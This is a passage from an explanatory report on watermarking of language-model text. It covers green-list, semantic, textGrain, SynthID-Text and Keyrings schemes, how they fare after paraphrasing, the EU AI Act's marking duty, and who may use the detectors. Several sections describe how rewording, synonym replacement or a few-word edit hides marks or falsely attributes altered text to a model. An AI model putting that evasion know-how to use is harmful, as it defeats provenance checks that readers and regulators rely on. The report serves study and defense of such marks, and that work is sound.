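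Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because the models, the texts and the strength of the paraphrasing all affect them. After DIPPER paraphrasing, the ordinary green-list watermark had a detection rate of at least 78% in tests by Feng and colleagues, but less than 1% in tests by Li and colleagues.

Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, ran many of these watermarks under the same conditions. Their own design adds up the embeddings of all the sentences and tests whether the total points along a secret direction. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate on news texts, before and after a language model with 27 billion parameters rewrote the whole text:

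| Watermark | Qwen3-1.7B, before | Qwen3-1.7B, rewritten | OPT-1.3B, before | OPT-1.3B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 10.6% | 99.8% | 4.2% |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 8.8% | 99.6% | 13.2% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 37.0% | 99.4% | 48.0% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 60.2% | 90.2% | 67.2% |
| SemField-PL | 99.6% | 76.0% | 99.8% | 69.2% |

Semantic watermarks have clearly improved since SemStamp, but SAMark missed 10% to 14% of unedited watermarked texts, and SemField-PL needs 64 candidates per sentence. Each team's design did best in that team's own paraphrasing tests, so an independent comparison would be useful. Both models in the table are small, and generating dozens of candidates with a large one would cost a provider far more.

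### Stored outputs and improbable words

A provider can recognize its own text without a watermark by storing everything its model writes and searching those outputs for a close match to a suspicious text. Krishna and colleagues proposed this retrieval method in 2023 as a defense against paraphrasing. Replacing one word in five leaves most of a text unchanged, so a match should still be possible. In the reliability tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, though, retrieval did worse than the watermark on longer texts after an attack. The method also requires a provider to keep every user's output, and it cannot recognize text from anyone else's model.

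Shi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, looking for traces of the replacement. Words that the attacker inserts are often red, and the original model would often have given them a low probability. A detector could therefore run the watermarked model over the text and check whether the red tokens are unusually improbable. Human writing also contains words that the model gives a low probability, so the check could flag it unless other evidence pointed to the watermark. The check would also lose an advantage of the green-list detector, which doesn't need to run a language model.

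### Why a sturdy watermark is easier to misuse

If a watermark survives edits, someone can change a name or a date in a model's watermarked answer and present the false version as the model's own words. This form of spoofing requires no knowledge of the key. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a few changes gave Alan Turing the wrong birth year and nationality, and the z-score stayed at 5.98.

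Pang and colleagues then had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each of many watermarked texts to make them inaccurate. About 94% still scored above the strict threshold of 4. In a manual check of 100 results, 92 were fluent and had an inaccurate or opposite meaning. Pang and colleagues concluded that a robust watermark alone cannot prove that a text is authentic. A digital signature can, because any change invalidates it, but for the same reason it cannot identify machine text that someone has edited.

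Feng and colleagues built a system called Cocktail that puts both a robust watermark and a fragile one into every token. The robust one depends only on nearby tokens. The fragile one depends on all the preceding text, so one changed word disrupts it from that point on. If the detector finds the robust mark but not the fragile one, it reports that the text came from the model and was later changed.

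Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts and wrongly flagged 1% of intact ones. No single-signal watermark flagged more than 23.1% of the altered texts. The alterations included random word replacements affecting 5% or 10% of the tokens, fewer than in the UCLA attack. Cocktail can report tampering only while the robust mark survives, so an attacker who removes that mark also avoids the tampering check. Changes to the last few words are also hard to detect because little text follows them.

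### What impossibility results assume

Ai and He proved a limit on how well any watermark can withstand rewriting. Suppose the possible texts fall into groups, and an attacker can turn a text into any other text in its group. P_k is the probability that the model writes a text in group k, and α is the allowed false positive rate. If the watermark leaves the model's overall output probabilities unchanged, the share of machine texts that the detector misses is at least

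Σ max(P_k − α, 0)

where the sum runs over all groups. With 100 equally likely groups and α = 1%, this minimum is zero, so perfect detection is possible in principle. An attacker who can turn any text into any other puts all texts into one group with a probability of 1. The detector then misses at least 99% of machine texts, which is no better than flagging 1% of all texts at random.

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a well-known impossibility result, also assumes an attacker who can rewrite without limit. Such an attacker can keep changing a text until none of the original word choices remain, as long as they can check that each new version is still good. The result does not apply to an attacker who may replace only 20% of the words, as in the UCLA tests. But a thorough rewrite now takes little effort. In the comparison by Gumma and colleagues, a single pass through another language model hid the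 watermark in about nine in ten green-list texts.

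## Text watermarks in use in 2026: what edits do to them and what the law asks

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Other large AI companies followed only in 2026, when a European Union law began to require them to mark what their models write. They chose watermarks that readers would not notice and that would not lower the quality of the text. This choice limits how strong the signal can be and how much editing it can survive.

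### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the Act sets no minimum detection rate. A watermark that a determined editor can remove may therefore comply.

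The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's input largely unchanged. Information Age also reports an exception for very short text. Systems already on the market on August 2 had a transition period, reportedly until December 2.

The European Commission's AI Office issued a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organizations had signed it by August 2, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Watermarking is one of the marking techniques the Code accepts, and signatories commit to providing a way to detect their marks.

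Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when text is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A text can therefore carry a watermark even when nobody has to tell readers that it is AI-generated.

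### OpenAI's watermark of 2024

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company called the mark trivial for bad actors to circumvent. Rewording a text with another model, for instance, could defeat it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Nemecek and colleagues list the further concern that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations if a detector checks millions of texts.

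### How textGrain works

OpenAI announced a new watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on October 5, 2026. The company planned to add it within weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. Developers anywhere who build on certain OpenAI models can turn it on themselves, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

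The green-list watermark makes some tokens more likely than the model intended. textGrain avoids this bias by changing only the randomness with which the model picks among its options. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure for each token:

1. A keyed function of the preceding tokens sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with random numbers. The table has a row for each block and several columns.
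2. The program selects one column, with equal chances for each, and shifts probability toward blocks that have high numbers in it. Across all columns the shifts cancel out, so each block keeps the overall probability that the model gave it.
3. An "entropy budget" caps the shift. The key influences the choice without fully determining it, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.
4. The model draws a token from the selected block, using its original probabilities within that block.

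The detector rebuilds the table and looks up the number that belonged to each token's block. It converts this number to a percentile Y between 0 and 1. In unmarked text every percentile is equally likely, while in marked text high ones are more common. The detector adds up the evidence from all tokens:

T = −Σ log(1 − Y)

An unmarked token adds 1 to this total on average. An unmarked text with 400 scored tokens therefore totals about 400, with a standard deviation of 20, and a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of about 448, which is 12% above the average. With 200 tokens, the threshold is 17% above the average, so a watermark with the same signal per token is easier to miss.

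In OpenAI's results, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where wording can vary less.

### What synonyms do to textGrain

OpenAI also tested synonym replacement, the kind of edit Shi and colleagues used in 2023. On 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% before editing to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced and 17% when 25% were replaced.

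These losses are larger than they would be if each synonym removed only its own token's evidence. If the detector's totals follow a bell curve whose width stays the same after editing, the three rates imply that about 73% of the signal survived the lighter edit, which left 90% of the words unchanged, and about 37% survived the heavier one, which left 75% unchanged. The extra loss is probably because a new word also spoils the evidence from the tokens right after it, as with the green list. As a rough estimate, the figures fit a loss of evidence from two or three further tokens per replacement.

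In the 2023 tests, replacing up to 20% of the words cut detection of the stronger green-list mark from 96% to 35% in one case and from 95% to 61% in another. Under OpenAI's heavier edit, detection of textGrain fell to 17%, even though the texts were four times as long, which should have helped the detector. These results don't show which watermark resists editing better, because OpenAI's edit changed more words and the 2023 watermark could distort the model's probabilities, which textGrain is not allowed to do. Both sets of tests do show that changing a minority of the words is enough to hide most marked texts of these lengths.

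A better detector might recover some of the loss, but Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved limits on how much. Let ε be the share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing. Let Δ be the model's uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability of its most likely next token. With textGrain's default of a fixed number of columns, and an entropy budget that is not too small, a detector can reliably recognize a long text of n tokens only if

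n ε² Δ² is large.

The detector needs about four times as much text if editing halves the share of marked tokens, or if the model's uncertainty halves. For the Gumbel-max watermark, an older design that also leaves the model's probabilities intact, detection depends on n ε² Δ, where n is the number of tokens, ε is the share still marked and Δ is the model's uncertainty. Halving the uncertainty therefore only about doubles the text its detector needs. The newer watermark's disadvantage matters most for predictable text.

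The extra difficulty comes from the small number of columns, not from preserving randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built another scheme that preserves just as much randomness but remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. They also found that, when the number of columns is fixed, OpenAI's simple sum works wherever any detector could. However, its miss rate falls more slowly than necessary as texts get longer, and they propose a replacement that uses the same token scores. Their theorems describe the limit for very long texts, so they can't be used to estimate how many 400-token essays the replacement would catch.

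### SynthID-Text and Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a version of SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind published this method in 2024, and Google uses it in Gemini. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, and a function that depends on a key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a score called a g-value. Candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances, with ties broken at random. Each later round uses new g-values. The detector recomputes the g-values of the finished text and checks whether their average is unusually high.

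A single round with two candidates shows where the signal comes from. Suppose each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If both candidates are the same token, the key has nothing to decide. If they differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 in three cases out of four. The winner's average g-value is therefore

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the chance that both draws produce the same token. For two equally likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, C is 1/2 and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Where the model is 99% sure of the next token, the average is only about 0.505. Neither candidate has an advantage until the key assigns the g-values, so over many keys each word still wins as often as the model intended. SynthID-Text can also run in a stronger mode that gives up this property.

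Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the same reason for weaker marks in factual passages and code. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will. Anthropic gave no detection rates there, so the effect of editing on Claude's mark cannot be compared with its effect on textGrain.

Independent researchers have had to test the open-source version of SynthID-Text instead. In tests for SynGuard, a 2025 design that combines SynthID-Text with a semantic watermark, paraphrasing a text or translating it into another language and back made SynthID-Text's own mark much harder to detect. Nemecek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the published literature, which also indicates that the mark largely survives light edits.

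Nemecek and colleagues tested how watermarking affected the quality of text from two open models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, but detection of the marked code was close to chance. The result from the first model gives some support to users who feared that watermarking would damage Claude's code, but neither result can settle what happens in Claude, because its settings are not public.

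The shortage of evidence also affected the public debate. Some users called the watermark useless because anyone could remove it, while others objected that it was impossible to avoid. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than ten thousand people had bookmarked a program that supposedly removed it, although nobody had published evidence that the program worked.

### Which Claude models carry the mark

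Anthropic first committed to watermarking models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026, with older ones to follow, though early reports described the watermark as a feature of new models only. By December 3, the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* included new models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and several from before the August date, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

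Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT text only in the EU by default.

### Mistral's Keyrings and TextOrca

In *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, the French AI company Mistral describes a third approach, a watermark called Keyrings and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings builds on the Gumbel-max method, which derives from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The method uses a key to assign each possible next token a random number, combines that number with the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result. Over many keys, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify.

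With a single key, the model tends to answer the same prompt in the same way. textGrain avoids this by leaving part of each choice to chance. Keyrings instead holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one set for each request. It can also mix the keyed numbers with private randomness, which makes the answers more varied and the mark slightly harder to detect. A detector that must try more sets of keys is more likely to find a match by accident, so it needs a stricter threshold.

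TextOrca gives more weight to tokens that are likely to carry more evidence. It then calculates an upper limit on the probability that unmarked text would score as high as the text being tested, so its threshold does not need to be tuned on human writing. Mistral verified the mathematical guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

On outputs of 256 tokens, Mistral detected 91% to 95% of marked responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in OpenAI's published tests. Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text and textGrain when Mistral set all three to reduce the variety of answers by a similar amount. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison. As with the semantic watermarks, each developer's comparison favored its own design. Mistral's detection rates are for unedited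 responses and don't show how many it could still detect after someone replaces a quarter of the words.

### What a found or missing mark can show

A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for a detector to find a mark, or someone may have edited, paraphrased or translated it. It may also come from a model that adds no watermark or from another company's model, since each detector recognizes only marks made with its own keys.

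Finding a watermark in a text also doesn't show that a machine was the author. Anthropic warns that when people use Claude to proofread, translate or summarize, the output can carry a mark even if the ideas or the original text came from someone else. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude clean it up.

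The more the model rewrites, the more likely such a mark is. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the author's, and Anthropic expects there may be too few changes to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. Translation is therefore a bigger problem than proofreading for people who write in a second language, one of the groups OpenAI was concerned about in 2024. The legal exemption for standard editing does little to help them, because Anthropic builds the watermark into the model and does not switch it off for particular tasks.

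Signed metadata can record more about a file's history than a watermark can. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and photo editors also use, a program attaches a cryptographically signed note about where the file came from. Anthropic adds these notes to supported files that Claude creates or processes, and anyone can check them with a free tool. But the note belongs to the file, not to its words, so copying a paragraph into an email leaves the note behind, while a watermark in the text can remain. OpenAI points out that uploads, screenshots and format changes can also destroy the metadata in images, so it adds an invisible watermark to its images as well.

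### Who may use the detectors

Most people who receive a suspicious text cannot check it for these watermarks. Rijo reports that OpenAI limits its detector to researchers and expert organizations it approves case by case, because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, and for some companies that must check their own output. Both companies' image-checking tools are open to the public.

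An example shows why errors worry the providers. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 1,000 of them written by a model that watermarks its text. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 950 marked essays and 90 unmarked ones, so about nine in ten flags are correct. If users first replace a quarter of the words and detection falls to 17%, the detector flags only 170 marked essays and still flags 90 unmarked ones. More than a third of the flags are then wrong, and 830 marked essays are missed. Pang and colleagues found that an open detector would also help attackers remove the watermark.

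The argument for wider access is that a watermark nobody can check does little for the public the law is meant to inform. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains how the marks work but notes that most readers cannot test for them. Aaronson, whose proposal inspired several of these designs, has regretted the lack of effective public tools.

Nemecek and colleagues object that restricted access also leaves the companies' assurances untested. Anthropic, for example, states that nobody can trace Claude's watermark to a user. The published method contains no information about users, but a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could identify the customer by checking which key matched, and outsiders could not detect this by experiment. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence that any company does this. They propose accredited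 audits of the keys and settings, publication of matching outputs with and without the mark, and a shared test of how well each mark survives editing. Audits would not require opening the detectors to attackers, but a teacher with a single essay would still depend on each provider for an answer.
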